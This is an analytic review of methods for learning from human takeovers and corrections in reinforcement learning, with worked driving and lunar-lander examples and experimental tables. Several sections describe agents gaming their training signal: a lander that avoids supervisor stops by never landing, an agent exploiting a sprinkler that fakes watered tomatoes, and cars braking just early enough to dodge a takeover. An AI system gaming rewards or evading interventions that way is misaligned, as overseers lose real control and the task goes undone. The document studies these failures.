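The designer has to list the features that the residual may contain, and in both tasks the list included the one that mattered. Suppose the list for the car contains speed but not clearance. The driver's wide passes are all slow, so MEReQ fits them with a penalty on speed. To make the wide pass nine times as likely as the close one, the residual must deduct 6.5 points for every 10 metres per second, which brings the total weight on speed to −5.5. The car then appears to have learned the detail perfectly in the situations it trained on, but on an empty road it also chooses 6 metres per second over 10 nine times out of ten. If it can pass the cyclist slowly at half a metre, it is as likely to do so as to pass slowly at 1.5 metres.

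A feature may be missing if the correction would be a strange way to achieve anything the known features describe. A driver who only wanted to go more slowly, for example, would have braked without steering outwards. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) developed a method for robots whose features may not cover what the person wants. The robot learns less from corrections that its features explain poorly. They report that the method reduced unintended learning in a study with people and a real robot arm, but it doesn't teach the robot a missing feature such as clearance.

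Residual Q-learning also requires the prior policy to be optimal for some reward. This is formally easy to satisfy, because any policy that gives every action some probability is the maximum-entropy policy for the reward α log π(a | s). But that reward is also high for the policy's faults. If the car brakes for no reason at nine green lights out of ten, the reward for braking there is 2.2 points higher than for driving on (with α = 1). The human then has to correct a defect as if it were a preference, and can do so only if some residual feature distinguishes braking from driving on. A nearly deterministic prior policy is also hard to change. If it makes a wide pass only once in a million times, the residual has to add nearly 14 points to make the wide pass as likely as the close one.

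MEReQ needs a simulator to estimate the agent's average features and retrain its policy, so errors in the simulator affect the learned weights. Suppose simulated cyclists ride 0.3 metres closer to the kerb than real ones. The simulator then overstates the agent's clearance by 0.3 metres, and the agent's simulated average reaches the human's 1.4 metres when it passes widely only 60 per cent of the time. Training stops there, with a weight of 0.8 instead of 2.6.

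Chen and colleagues also note that the simulated runs cause delays between rounds of human supervision. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) offers a partial alternative, in which the agent plans its actions with a learned model of its surroundings. In three simulated movement tasks, it matched the rewards of residual reinforcement learning, using 2,000 steps of data for the model instead of 4 million steps of training. However, it adapts the policy to an added reward that somebody has already specified, so a separate method would have to infer that reward from corrections.

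The last assumption is that the human's corrections reflect one stable reward. In the highway trials, the person was told to keep right where possible and could see the basic and residual rewards of the current state on screen. Other supervisors are unlikely to be so consistent. Someone might leave cyclists 1.5 metres on a quiet day and 1 metre when late for work, and MEReQ would fit a single weight to both. Because it keeps the takeovers from every round, it also adapts slowly if the supervisor's standards change. Consistent mistakes also distort the inferred reward. If a driver always ends up in the queue behind a lorry by mistake, MEReQ would treat that as a preference.

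### Repairing the reward by comparing trajectories

Two methods from 2025 avoid the list of features by having a neural network compute the residual. The network can learn about clearance as long as its input includes the cyclist's position. Both methods learn from comparisons of trajectories instead of corrections.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start from a reward that a designer or a language model has written, or that a program has inferred from demonstrations. A network adds a correction between −1 and 1 to this starting reward at each step. The limit keeps the starting reward influential but also restricts which errors the network can repair. If the starting reward favoured the close pass by 4 points in a single step, corrections of at most 1 point up or down could not reverse the order. The researchers therefore scale down starting rewards that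 vary too widely.

Their main comparison was with PEBBLE, a method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. In simulated tasks such as pressing a button or opening a door, the agents normally received about 5,000 comparisons. With a tenth of that number, PEBBLE succeeded less than 60 per cent of the time, while agents that started from a hand-written or language-model reward succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time. On the button task, the method also coped better with wrong labels than a similar method without a starting reward:

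| Wrong labels | Hand-written reward plus residual | Whole reward from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.8% success | 16.0% success |
| 15% | 46.0% success | 2.3% success |

The method still reached 100 per cent when the researchers reversed the sign of the hand-written reward. The network receives the starting reward as an input, so it can learn that low values are good. In a trial with five volunteers and 400 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to open a window faster and more reliably with this method than with PEBBLE. Cao and colleagues then moved policies from simulation to a real arm. In the hardest task, picking up a block and carrying it to a target, their method succeeded in 95 per cent of trials and PEBBLE in none, though a program supplied the labels for both.

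The other method, Preference-Based Reward Repair by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, compares the current agent with a reference policy and mainly lowers rewards that were too high. They tested it on flawed rewards for motorway traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and a small tomato-watering game. A program labelled all the comparisons, which ranged from 361 per round for traffic and tomatoes to 6,241 for the pandemic. In every task except traffic, the method did significantly better than each competing method in at least one round.

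Those rivals included the method of Cao and colleagues, and the tomato game shows why it struggled. A sprinkler in the game makes dry tomatoes look watered, which raises the proxy reward, so the agent goes straight there. Cao's method compares the agent's trips only with each other. Among trips to the sprinkler, the labels prefer those that water more tomatoes on the way, so the network raises the reward for that one route, and the agent never learns about the tomatoes elsewhere. In Preference-Based Reward Repair, the agent is compared with a reference policy that waters a few tomatoes. The labels prefer the reference policy, so the network lowers the reward for the sprinkler and the agent starts to look elsewhere.

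The reference policy doesn't have to be good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got much the same results with a random one, presumably because a random policy also does things that the agent would not. A human takeover provides this contrast without a reference policy, because the driver immediately demonstrates a pass that the agent would not have tried.

This method needs a proxy that contains some useful information. It did not come close to the best possible score in the tomato game when the proxy was a random network. Cao and colleagues found their own method robust to a random starting reward, but they tested this on a robot task that agents can also learn from comparisons alone.

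### Carrying the lesson to new situations

A learned residual should generalise better than a copied action when the right action changes between situations but the reason for it stays the same. In the close pass from the first section, the driver steered out by 2 degrees from 20 metres back and passed at 1.6 metres. If the next cyclist is towing a trailer that sticks out 0.4 metres further, copying the 2 degrees leaves 1.2 metres. An agent that values clearance, and measures it to the trailer, can work out that leaving the same room takes about 3 degrees. If the road is too narrow or its steering too imprecise, it can also wait behind the cyclist, which the driver never demonstrated.

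Experiments support parts of this argument. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used their repaired rewards to train new agents from scratch, and these agents performed nearly as well as possible in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. Copied actions would be far less useful to an agent that moves differently. But the new agents faced the same tasks as the old ones. Performance in the insulin task also eventually fell when training continued for much longer, so the repaired reward still had flaws that an agent could exploit. Bajcsy and colleagues left open when a robot should apply a learned objective to a new task.

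There is also evidence that the human's action can be a poor target even in familiar situations. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot to reproduce people's small adjustments in three precision tasks. It succeeded in 11 of 36 trials, compared with 12 without any adjustments. It succeeded in 27 when a reward for completing the task determined the adjustments and the human corrections only guided the search for them.

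A residual can also generalise too broadly. If the feature is the distance to the nearest object, a correction made near a cyclist also changes how the car passes parked vans, and the car may swing towards oncoming traffic to leave 1.5 metres beside an empty van. An agent that had copied the driver's steering only near cyclists would be less likely to do this. The driver could correct the car at the first van, but a single weight on distance cannot fit both corrections, so the designer would have to give cyclists and vans separate features.

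## Using the moment of intervention as the only reward

Most of the methods so far treat what the human does after taking over as an example of good behaviour, but it may be a bad example if the human acted in a hurry. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that copies the driver learns to make emergency stops. The timing of the takeover is more useful, because it shows that the car should not have got into that situation.

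Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback (RLIF) learns only from when the human intervenes. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0, including the steps that the human drives. All the steps go into the replay buffer, and an off-policy algorithm trains on them as usual, without any proxy reward. The highest possible return is 0, which the agent gets if the human never interrupts it.

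Suppose the car takes ten steps per second and is heading for a stationary queue. The driver brakes hard when the car has almost arrived, and nothing the car could do in the last three seconds would prevent this takeover. Q-learning passes the −1 back through those 30 steps and shrinks it by 1 per cent each time, so coasting three seconds before the takeover is worth −0.74. Braking gently at that point avoids the takeover and is worth 0. The agent therefore learns to slow down early, although the driver never demonstrated this. PVP would instead raise the value of approaching without slowing, because the +1 for the emergency stop would spread back to the steps before it.

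But the agent learns this only if the driver also takes over from cars that brake late. If it can prevent a takeover by slamming on the brakes a moment before the driver would, it gets no penalty and has no reason to slow down sooner. Real drivers would probably get nervous and take over earlier than that, but the agent would still learn to brake only early enough to prevent the takeover.

Two older systems also learned from interruptions. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent play Atari games for 4.5 hours and blocked catastrophic actions, and the agent received a penalty for each one. A classifier then took over the blocking. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, but in Road Runner it only reduced deaths from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) trained a network to predict when a person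 would switch off a pavement robot's autonomy, and the robot then steered to avoid this. After 17.4 kilometres of data with 1,926 disengagements, it travelled 87.5 metres between interruptions on new pavements, compared with 13.4 for behaviour cloning. A reinforcement learning agent with the same data and a reward of −1 per disengagement travelled only 2.0 metres. RLIF uses essentially that reward, so much of its success must come from better learning algorithms.

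### How bad an action must be before the human steps in

Luo and colleagues separate the human's skill from their judgement. One policy chooses the human's action a_h when they are in control, and a separate set of Q-values, Q_ref, determines what they think of the agent's action a. In their model, the probability of a takeover in state s is

β if Q_ref(s, a_h) > Q_ref(s, a) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

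They set β to about 0.95, so the human overlooks 5 per cent of bad actions and interrupts 5 per cent of acceptable ones. These random errors do little harm, since the agent still loses an average of 0.95 points for a bad action and 0.05 for an acceptable one. The threshold δ matters more. It is how much worse the agent's action can be than the human's before the human objects.

Suppose the driver considers a pass 1 point worse for every 10 centimetres below 1.5 metres, and δ is 4. A pass at 0.9 metres is 6 points worse than the driver's own and nearly always leads to a takeover. A pass at 1.1 metres is 4 points worse, so the driver tolerates it. The agent therefore gets the same reward for passing at 1.1, 1.3 or 1.5 metres, and training won't teach it to prefer the widest pass. If the designer adds the proxy reward, which slightly favours the straighter line, the agent will settle at 1.1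 metres.

HG-DAgger and PVP miss such passes too, but when the driver does take over, they train the agent on the steering that follows, which leaves 1.5 metres. RLIF stores that steering with a reward of 0, the same reward it gives a pass at 1.1 metres. This keeps the agent from copying the driver's mistakes, but also from learning how far the driver moved over.

In their simulations, Luo and colleagues replaced the fixed δ with a relative threshold. The simulated human usually takes over if the agent's action is worth less than 97 per cent of the human's. The tolerance therefore depends on how much return remains. With 100 points of return left, the human tolerates a loss of up to 3 points and corrects the pass at 0.9 metres. With 300 points left, the limit is 9 and the human does not correct the same pass. A real driver is unlikely to become more careful about cyclists towards the end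 of a journey, so this rule, though convenient for simulations, is a doubtful model of people.

A sharp threshold is also an idealisation. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, let the probability of a takeover rise smoothly:

Φ(Q(s, a_h) − Q_expected(s) − c).

Here Q_expected is the average value of what the human expects the robot to do, and c reflects the effort of intervening. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. If c is 4 and the driver predicts each pass correctly, the clearances in the example produce these results:

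| Clearance | Points worse than the driver's pass | Takeovers, sharp threshold (β = 0.95) | Takeovers, smooth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 metres | 6 | 95% | 98% |
| 1.1 metres | 4 | 5% | 50% |
| 1.3 metres | 2 | 5% | 2.3% |
| 1.4 metres | 1 | 5% | 0.13% |

In the smooth model, the agent can learn that 1.4 metres is better than 1.3, because the driver's inconsistency makes takeovers slightly rarer as the clearance grows. But the driver would take over only about once in 44 passes at 1.3 metres and once in 740 at 1.4. The agent could therefore learn a detail well below the threshold in principle, but it would need an impractical amount of driving to do so.

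Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their model with ten people who supervised a robot arm as it put a block through a matching hole. The model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on the same people's earlier sessions. If effort does raise the threshold, designers can teach finer details by making it easier to intervene, for instance with a control that responds to a light touch. The supervisor would then intervene more often, so teaching the extra detail would take more of their time.

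### What the theory guarantees

Luo and colleagues prove a bound on how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. Let V* be the return of that policy under the intended reward, and let V_human and V_ref be the returns of the human's policy and of the reference policy behind the human's judgement. Then

V* − V_agent ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_human) + δε/(1 − γ),

where ε is the share of the agent's states in which its action differs from the human's or from the reference policy's, whichever share is larger.

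The first part is how far the better of the two policies falls short of the best policy, and the second is how much the agent can lose without provoking a takeover. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so no policy can earn more than 100. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.2, the agent differs in the equivalent of 20 discounted steps and loses at most 0.1 points in each, or 2 points in total. If the best policy earns 95, the reference 90 and the human 82, the reference falls 5 points short, so the agent ends up at most 7 points below the best.

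For DAgger, Ross and colleagues have uTε in place of the second part. Their T corresponds to 1/(1 − γ), and their u, the harm done by the worst single error, corresponds to δ. An agent that the human never has reason to interrupt cannot make an error that ruins the whole drive, so δ can be far smaller than u.

Luo and colleagues compare their result with a different bound, which they also attribute to DAgger:

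V* − V_agent ≤ V* − V_human + δε/(1 − γ).

In the example, this allows a shortfall of 15 points instead of 7. The paper concludes that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. But the second bound also describes an agent that learns to avoid interruptions, except that the human judges by their own policy's standards. A real DAgger agent imitates the human's actions, and its remaining errors can lose more than δ. The comparison therefore shows the value of a better judge but does not establish how RLIF compares with imitation.

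The proof's three main assumptions are that the agent finds a policy that fully maximises the intervention reward, that β is above one half, and that the human has no reason to interrupt either the reference policy or their own. The last is the most restrictive. In the proof, the human objects to any action more than δ worse than the reference policy's. If they would never object to their own actions, each of those must be within δ of the reference, so their total return can be at most δ/(1 − γ) below the reference policy's, or 10 points in the example. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee a large improvement over the human unless δ is large, which would also allow the agent larger losses.

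The theorem does not cover a robot operator with good judgement but clumsy hands, who would often want to interrupt their own movements. Learning from such people is much of what makes RLIF attractive, but the evidence for it comes from experiments.

### Clumsy experts with good judgement

Luo and colleagues began with a journey across a 6-by-6 grid, where they could calculate the best policy exactly. Each round had five journeys, and the agent received only the intervention reward. After 20 rounds, it chose the right actions along the route from start to goal, although its Q-values differed from the true ones.

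They then simulated experts of varying skill in harder tasks. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot has to walk, and a score of 100 matches a good reference controller. In the Adroit pen task, a robotic hand with 24 movable joints has to turn a pen to a given orientation, and the score is the percentage of successes. The first RLIF column in the table shows results when takeovers depended on Q-values, and the next shows results when they happened at random. The HG-DAgger expert took over whenever its action differed enough from the agent's.

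| Task and expert's level | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | Cloning the starting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, about 110% | 108.99 | 106.51 | 53.55 | 44.46 |
| Walker2d, about 20% | 102.85 | 19.11 | 11.94 | 44.46 |
| Pen, about 90% | 88.47 | 42.87 | 73.47 | 54.13 |
| Pen, about 10% | 64.04 | 28.33 | 28.53 | 54.13 |

With the 20 per cent expert in Walker2d, HG-DAgger scored far below an agent that only copied the starting data, so the corrections made its agent worse. RLIF scored five times as much as the expert. With the weakest expert in the pen task, RLIF's results were less reliable, with a standard deviation of 18 points.

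When takeovers in Walker2d happened at random, RLIF's agent scored about as well as its expert, whether the expert was good or bad. This may be because only the agent's steps received the −1, which taught it to act like the expert. The pattern is weaker elsewhere. In Hopper, a similar task with a one-legged robot, the agent still scored 75 with random takeovers by a 15 per cent expert. Timing also mattered less when the expert was excellent. In Walker2d, when the 110 per cent expert took over at random and controlled 85 per cent of the steps, an HG-DAgger agent scored 112.70, slightly more than RLIF's.

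The result for the 20 per cent expert is puzzling, because the agent doesn't need to walk any better than the expert to avoid takeovers. The simulated human compares the agent's action with the expert's, so an agent that copied the expert exactly would rarely trigger one. Part of the explanation may be the starting data, ten recordings from a skilled controller. Luo and colleagues gave every step in them a reward of 0, the highest available, which could have steered the agent towards good walking. The other methods began with the same recordings but then also trained on the weak expert's actions. The experiment shows that RLIF can make good use of a clumsy expert, but not that it could have done so without skilled examples to start from.

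HG-DAgger also had less information about what good walking is. The Q-values behind RLIF's takeovers came from the data of a 110 per cent expert, even when a much weaker one took control. Luo and colleagues therefore tested worse judges in Walker2d:

| Expert who takes control | 110% judge | 60% judge | 10% judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110% | 108.99 | 85.91 | 78.90 |
| About 20% | 102.85 | 66.80 | 33.55 |

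How well the expert walked made little difference when the judge was good, but scores fell with a bad judge even when the expert was excellent. That second result varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 50). The agent with the worst judge and the 20 per cent expert did worse than one trained only to imitate the starting data. RLIF evidently needs skilled supervision rather than skilled corrections, so it suits tasks that are easier to judge than to do.

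The learning algorithm also matters. Luo and colleagues used RLPD, which combines recorded data with new experience and trains on each new step many times. When they replaced it with IQL, an algorithm designed for learning from fixed datasets, the average Walker2d score fell from 103.83 to 38.45.

RLIF also seems to need many interventions. Korkmaz and Bıyık compared it with their own method, MILE, which fits a policy and the smooth takeover model together. With only as many takeovers as MILE collected in 15 episodes, RLIF was unreliable in three of four simulated tasks and matched MILE in the fourth. The simulated humans followed MILE's takeover model, which probably gave it an advantage.

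### Real operators and late reactions

Simulated humans react instantly and never get distracted. Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a human operator who supervised a real robot arm through a 3D mouse. The operator took control from the agent by touching the mouse and returned it by letting go. The arm received ten commands a second and had five seconds for each attempt. The replay buffer started with only five imperfect recordings, so the agent lacked the kind of skilled examples it had in Walker2d.

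In the first task, the arm had to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, using camera images. It succeeded in all 20 test attempts after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes including resets and computation. In the second task, it had to hook a folded cloth and pull it open, and it reached a 95 per cent success rate after seven rounds. These results are impressive for so little training, but 20 attempts are too few to tell a perfect robot from a very good one. A robot that succeeds 86 per cent of the time would still complete all 20 attempts in about one of every 20 such tests. The tests also measured only whether the arm finished the task, so they don't show whether it learned details such as pushing the peg gently.

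RLIF puts the −1 on a single step, so a late reaction can put it on the wrong one. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently people time their interventions. Two operators watched 100 videos of robots failing, five times each, and marked when they would intervene. More than half of their interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 33 metres in that time, so a takeover prompted by a close pass could come well after the car has passed the cyclist, and the −1 would then fall on ordinary driving.

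Q-learning can pass a late penalty back to the mistake that caused it if the agent gets interrupted whatever it does after that mistake. But when the delay varies this much, the same action sometimes precedes a penalty and sometimes doesn't, so the agent needs more data to find the pattern. One remedy is to penalise a longer stretch. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes an earlier method, Expert Intervention Learning, which counts states as bad from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the human gives back control. The longer stretch is more likely to include the mistake, but the method also penalises harmless actions around it.

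GAINS instead estimates a range of possible returns for each action rather than a single average. The agent samples several actions and picks the one whose low-end returns are highest, so it avoids actions that only sometimes lead to a takeover. Two real robots learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug this way, succeeding more than 90 per cent of the time after 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly with the plug. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the operator's view was obstructed and that interventions came late or at the wrong moment. This result is a useful contrast to the peg experiment, since both tasks require a precise fit.

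*GAINS* also adds a reward of 10 for completing the task, so the agent no longer aims only to avoid interruptions. The penalty for a takeover then acts much like λ in the penalty methods, because the agent can trade it off against the task reward. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.97, finishing four steps sooner is worth about 1.1 points near the goal, slightly more than the 1 point lost in a takeover. The agent could therefore accept an interruption over a fine detail if it still finished sooner.

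*UniIntervene++* (2026) lets a second agent, which learns alongside the first, decide when to intervene, and keeps a person only as a backstop. This could make the timing more consistent and save human time. But the timing would then reflect the second agent's standards, and the signal could lose details that only the person cares about.

The extra reward for success in *GAINS* also guards against a different failure, in which the agent learns mainly to avoid takeovers. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* points out that an agent can sometimes avoid them without performing the task. When Zhang and colleagues ran RLIF without the extra reward on a simulated cabinet-opening task, the agent showed this failure, keeping pace for about 3,000 steps and then deteriorating rapidly.

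## The lunar lander that avoided interventions without landing

A simulated lunar lander is a clearer example of an agent that avoids interventions but still fails. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a supervisor who presses an emergency stop whenever the lander descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF, whose only reward is −1 for each intervention, learns to stay away from the ground, so the supervisor has no reason to stop it, but it never lands.

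The task is Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a standard test for reinforcement learning. The lander starts at the top of the screen with a random push and should come to rest on a pad. It earns 100 points for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash, with smaller amounts for approaching the pad, slowing down, staying level and saving fuel. A total of 200 counts as success. Fuel is unlimited, so the lander never has to land. The points are the intended reward in this experiment, but the agent never sees them.

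An emergency stop ends the attempt without showing the agent what to do instead. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth used such stops to keep a learning agent within the small part of the state space that its task required. This could make learning ten or more times faster, but with a slightly worse final policy. Those agents also had a reward for the task, whereas the lander has only the stops.

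### A map of all the policies

Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by its occupancy, which is how often it visits each state and takes each action there:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a).

The sum runs over all time steps t and gives later visits less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

In a tiny version of the task, the lander chooses once between landing gently, dropping fast and hovering until time runs out. A policy is then three probabilities that add up to 1, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The corners are the policies that always make the same choice, and the centre is the policy that makes each choice a third of the time. With more states and actions, the triangle becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents policies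 in the same way. The polytope's corners come from policies that never act at random, and every other policy is a mixture of them.

The map is useful because expected reward and intervention frequency are both weighted sums of the shares. If the supervisor stops only fast drops, the intervention frequency equals the share of fast drops, so it is zero along the side of the triangle that joins gentle landing to hovering. In larger tasks too, the policies with the fewest interventions form a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or a larger flat side.

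If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best policy's, the face contains only that policy. But if the supervisor objects to just one bad action in one state, the face includes policies that do almost anything in other states. Pronovost and colleagues define informativeness by the largest difference in intended reward between two policies on the face. The smaller the difference, the more informative the interventions. Suppose a gentle landing is worth 10 points and hovering is worth 0. If the supervisor stops only fast drops, the difference is 10, and if the supervisor also stops hovering, it falls to 0.

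Under this definition, interventions can count as perfectly informative even when every policy that avoids them fails. If a muddled supervisor stopped every landing, gentle or fast, only hovering would remain. The difference would again be zero, even though hovering fails the task. A small difference is therefore a good sign only if the face contains a good policy.

### Choosing among the uninterrupted policies

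All the policies on the face are equally good at avoiding stops, so the choice between them depends on the small bonus for acting at random that the learning algorithm behind RLIF adds. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as this bonus shrinks towards zero, the agent settles on the most random policy that causes no stops. On the face, this is the same as maximising a reward of zero with a bonus for randomness.

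Randomness favours places where many actions are allowed. Suppose the lander has four engine commands and three steps left after it decides whether to descend. If it stays high, all four commands are safe at every step, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible futures without an intervention. If it descends, only firing the main engine avoids an intervention, so there is only one such future. Without discounting, the agent chooses in proportion to the number of these futures, so it stays up 64 times out of 65. This is probably part of why RLIF's landers kept away from the ground.

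The alternative is to stay close to the prior policy π₀. The agent then minimises

(frequency of stops) + ω · KL(π‖π₀),

with the KL divergence averaged over the states it visits. For very small ω, this amounts to a reward of log π₀(a | s) on the face, again with a bonus for randomness. If every action has a certain outcome and nothing is discounted, the result is easy to picture: the agent behaves like the prior policy with the interrupted attempts taken out. A prior that drops fast half the time, lands gently 30 per cent of the time and hovers 20 per cent becomes a policy that lands 60 per cent of the time and hovers 40 per cent. The attempts to take out include those in which the lander does something the supervisor permits, such as gathering speed high up, that makes a later stop unavoidable.

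The paper proves that, for any ω above zero, the best policy under this objective has fewer stops than the prior, unless the prior already has as few as possible. The prior has the lowest possible KL term, so a policy with more stops would do worse on the stops term and no better on the KL term. The random bonus has no such guarantee, and if it is too large, the agent can end up with more stops than it started with.

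The "provable improvement over the prior" claimed in the abstract is a reduction in the number of interventions, and the intended reward can still fall. Suppose a hard landing is worth 8 points, a gentle one 10 and hovering 0, and the supervisor stops hard landings. A prior that lands hard 80 per cent of the time, lands gently 5 per cent and hovers 15 per cent would average 6.9 points without supervision. Removing the hard landings leaves it landing gently 25 per cent of the time and hovering 75 per cent, which eliminates the interventions but lowers the average reward by almost two thirds, to 2.5 points.

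Pronovost and colleagues also state that a small update brings the agent closer to an expert if the interventions fall mainly on things the agent does more often than the expert. Interventions on hard landings satisfy this condition if the expert always lands gently. The agent does move closer in the sense that its share of gentle landings rises from 5 to 25 per cent, but its share of hovering rises even more.

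### RIFT and its experiments

Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT) implements this objective. The agent acts until the attempt ends or the supervisor stops it. RIFT gives each step the same reward as RLIF, uses residual Q-learning to add that reward to the prior policy's own, and then collects more attempts with the updated policy.

Although a stop ends the attempt, the Q-learning update has to treat the lander as if it had continued. Otherwise each stop also removes all the reward that would have followed, which can matter far more than the −1 penalty. When the researchers treated stops as the end of the attempt in the update and removed the penalty, the agent still learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed.

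The researchers also changed the prior, because its exact action probabilities made training unstable. They replaced these with a bell curve centered on the action the prior would normally take. The logarithm of a bell curve falls with the squared distance from its center, so with ω = 0.001 RIFT in effect deducts 0.2 times the squared distance between its own action and the prior's. On an engine scale from −1 to 1, a difference of 0.5 loses 0.05 points per step, so twenty such steps lose as much as one stop.

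In the main tests, a program that had learned the best policy acted as supervisor. For the lander, its threshold B, which works like δ in RLIF, was 5 points for low informativeness, 3 for medium and 1 for high. The prior policies came from behaviour cloning and varied in skill.

A rough calculation suggests why the threshold B matters so much. Hovering for one step only postpones the landing. With γ = 0.99 and 100 points still to come, the delay lowers the return by 1 point, and firing the main engine lowers it by another 0.3. A supervisor with B = 1 would intervene over this 1.3-point loss, but one with B = 3 would not, so the lander could keep repeating the small mistake and never land.

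RIFT succeeded more often than RLIF at every level of informativeness, and its advantage was largest when the stops were least informative. The best ω was also larger in that case, though any value within a factor of ten of the best did nearly as well. RIFT also did better than both the prior policy and RLIF in two other simulated tasks, Bipedal Walker and Half Cheetah, in which a two-legged robot runs. The landers trained for 2.5 million steps, and at ten steps a second a person would have to watch for almost 70 hours to supervise them.

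Pronovost and colleagues also tested an unreliable supervisor. Their theory assumes that the chance of a stop depends only on the current state and action, and that some policy avoids stops entirely. The experiments include slow reactions, which break the first assumption, and random stops during good attempts, which break the second. The table gives success rates with two kinds of random error.

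| Probability of error | RLIF, needless stops | RIFT, needless stops | RLIF, missed stops | RIFT, missed stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 99% | 66% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 47% | 92% | 31% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 38% | 85% | 53% | 97% |
| 0.99 | 59% | 61% | 20% | 95% |

The probability of a needless stop is the chance of at least one in a whole attempt, while the probability of a missed stop applies to each step at which the supervisor should have intervened.

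RIFT hardly suffered when the supervisor missed 99 per cent of the bad steps. The geometry explains this well. If an action sometimes leads to a stop, however rarely, the policies that use it are not on the face, so random inattention weakens the signal without changing the face. But if a driver has a blind spot and never notices a certain kind of close pass, policies that make such passes stay on the face, however much more driving is done.

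Needless stops do more damage, because they also cut the attempt short, so the agent learns nothing from the rest of it. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage for RIFT even at extreme levels of this noise. That can't be right for the last row, where the two success rates differ by 2 points and vary by about 20 points between runs.

In other tests, the researchers replaced the threshold with simple rules, such as stopping the lander if its vertical speed entered a range that an expert's never did. Both methods learned to avoid the stops, but RLIF's landers did so by staying away from the ground, and two runs with the same rule could produce quite different flights. RIFT's landers usually reached the pad, though some crashed under the rules about horizontal movement because those rules did not cover hitting the ground.

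The researchers then made the rule so strict that it would have stopped the expert too. RIFT's landers descended more slowly than either the expert or the prior, and sometimes circled back for a second try. This is encouraging because neither the expert nor the prior had flown like that. The prior apparently gave the lander the aim of landing, and the stops changed how it tried to land.

RIFT did not benefit from a prior that added no information beyond the stops. One prior, trained only on the stops, succeeded about half the time, roughly as often as a cloned prior in the main tests. Starting from it still brought no real benefit over RLIF. With a random prior, RIFT did worse than an agent with no prior term. With ω = 100, the agent stayed close to the prior and did not improve.

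### Letting the proxy reward decide

Pronovost and colleagues assume that nobody has written down a reward for the task, but they note that other information about it, most obviously a proxy reward, could be added as an extra reward term. If the penalty for a stop is large enough, the agent will choose the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that the human never interrupts.

This would work for the lander because only a gentle landing would both earn the proxy reward and avoid intervention. The proxy rewards any touchdown, even a hard one, while the supervisor stops fast descents but allows hovering.

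In the harder case of the cyclist, suppose the driver again tolerates passes down to 1.1 metres, and the intended reward is the proxy reward minus the same 1 point per 10 centimetres below 1.5 metres. A pass at 0.9 metres then earns a proxy reward of 9.84 points and an intended reward of 3.84, a pass at 1.1 metres earns 9.76 and 5.76, and a pass at 1.5 metres earns 9.6 under both. Staying behind the cyclist forever earns nothing under either. The prior policy passes at 0.9 metres 60 per cent of the time, at 1.1 metres 10 per cent and at 1.5 metres 20 per cent, and stays behind the remaining 10 per cent, so its average intended reward is 4.8. The stops rule out the pass at 0.9 metres, and the table shows what the agent then does.

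| What decides on the face | Stays behind | Passes at 1.1 m | Passes at 1.5 m | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5.1 |
| Prior policy | 25% | 25% | 50% | 6.2 |
| Proxy reward | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5.8 |
| Proxy reward plus log π₀ | 0% | 37% | 63% | 8.2 |

The proxy corrects the mistake of staying behind the cyclist but again gets the fine detail of clearance wrong. The prior gets the clearance right more often but still waits behind the cyclist a quarter of the time. Adding the two works best here because the proxy strongly penalizes waiting but barely distinguishes between clearances, so the prior determines the clearance. If the prior usually passed at 1.1 metres, the combination would too.

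No rule for choosing between passes suits every supervisor. Two drivers might stop exactly the same passes, even though one is happy with 1.1 metres and the other would much prefer 1.5. Because their interventions are identical, any rule based on them will give both drivers the same distance and disappoint one.

Karwowski and colleagues help explain how a reasonable proxy reward can mislead an agent. They study Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise it. In their account, training at first moves the policy straight in the direction that raises the proxy, and the intended reward usually rises too. When the policy reaches the edge of the polytope, it can only move along that edge, where raising the proxy may lower the intended reward.

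Both stages appear in the cyclist example. Starting from equal shares, optimizing the proxy first shifts weight from waiting to the two passes almost equally, and the intended reward rises from 5.1 to 7.7. Once the car never waits, it can gain more proxy reward only by replacing wide passes with close ones, and the intended reward falls to 5.8.

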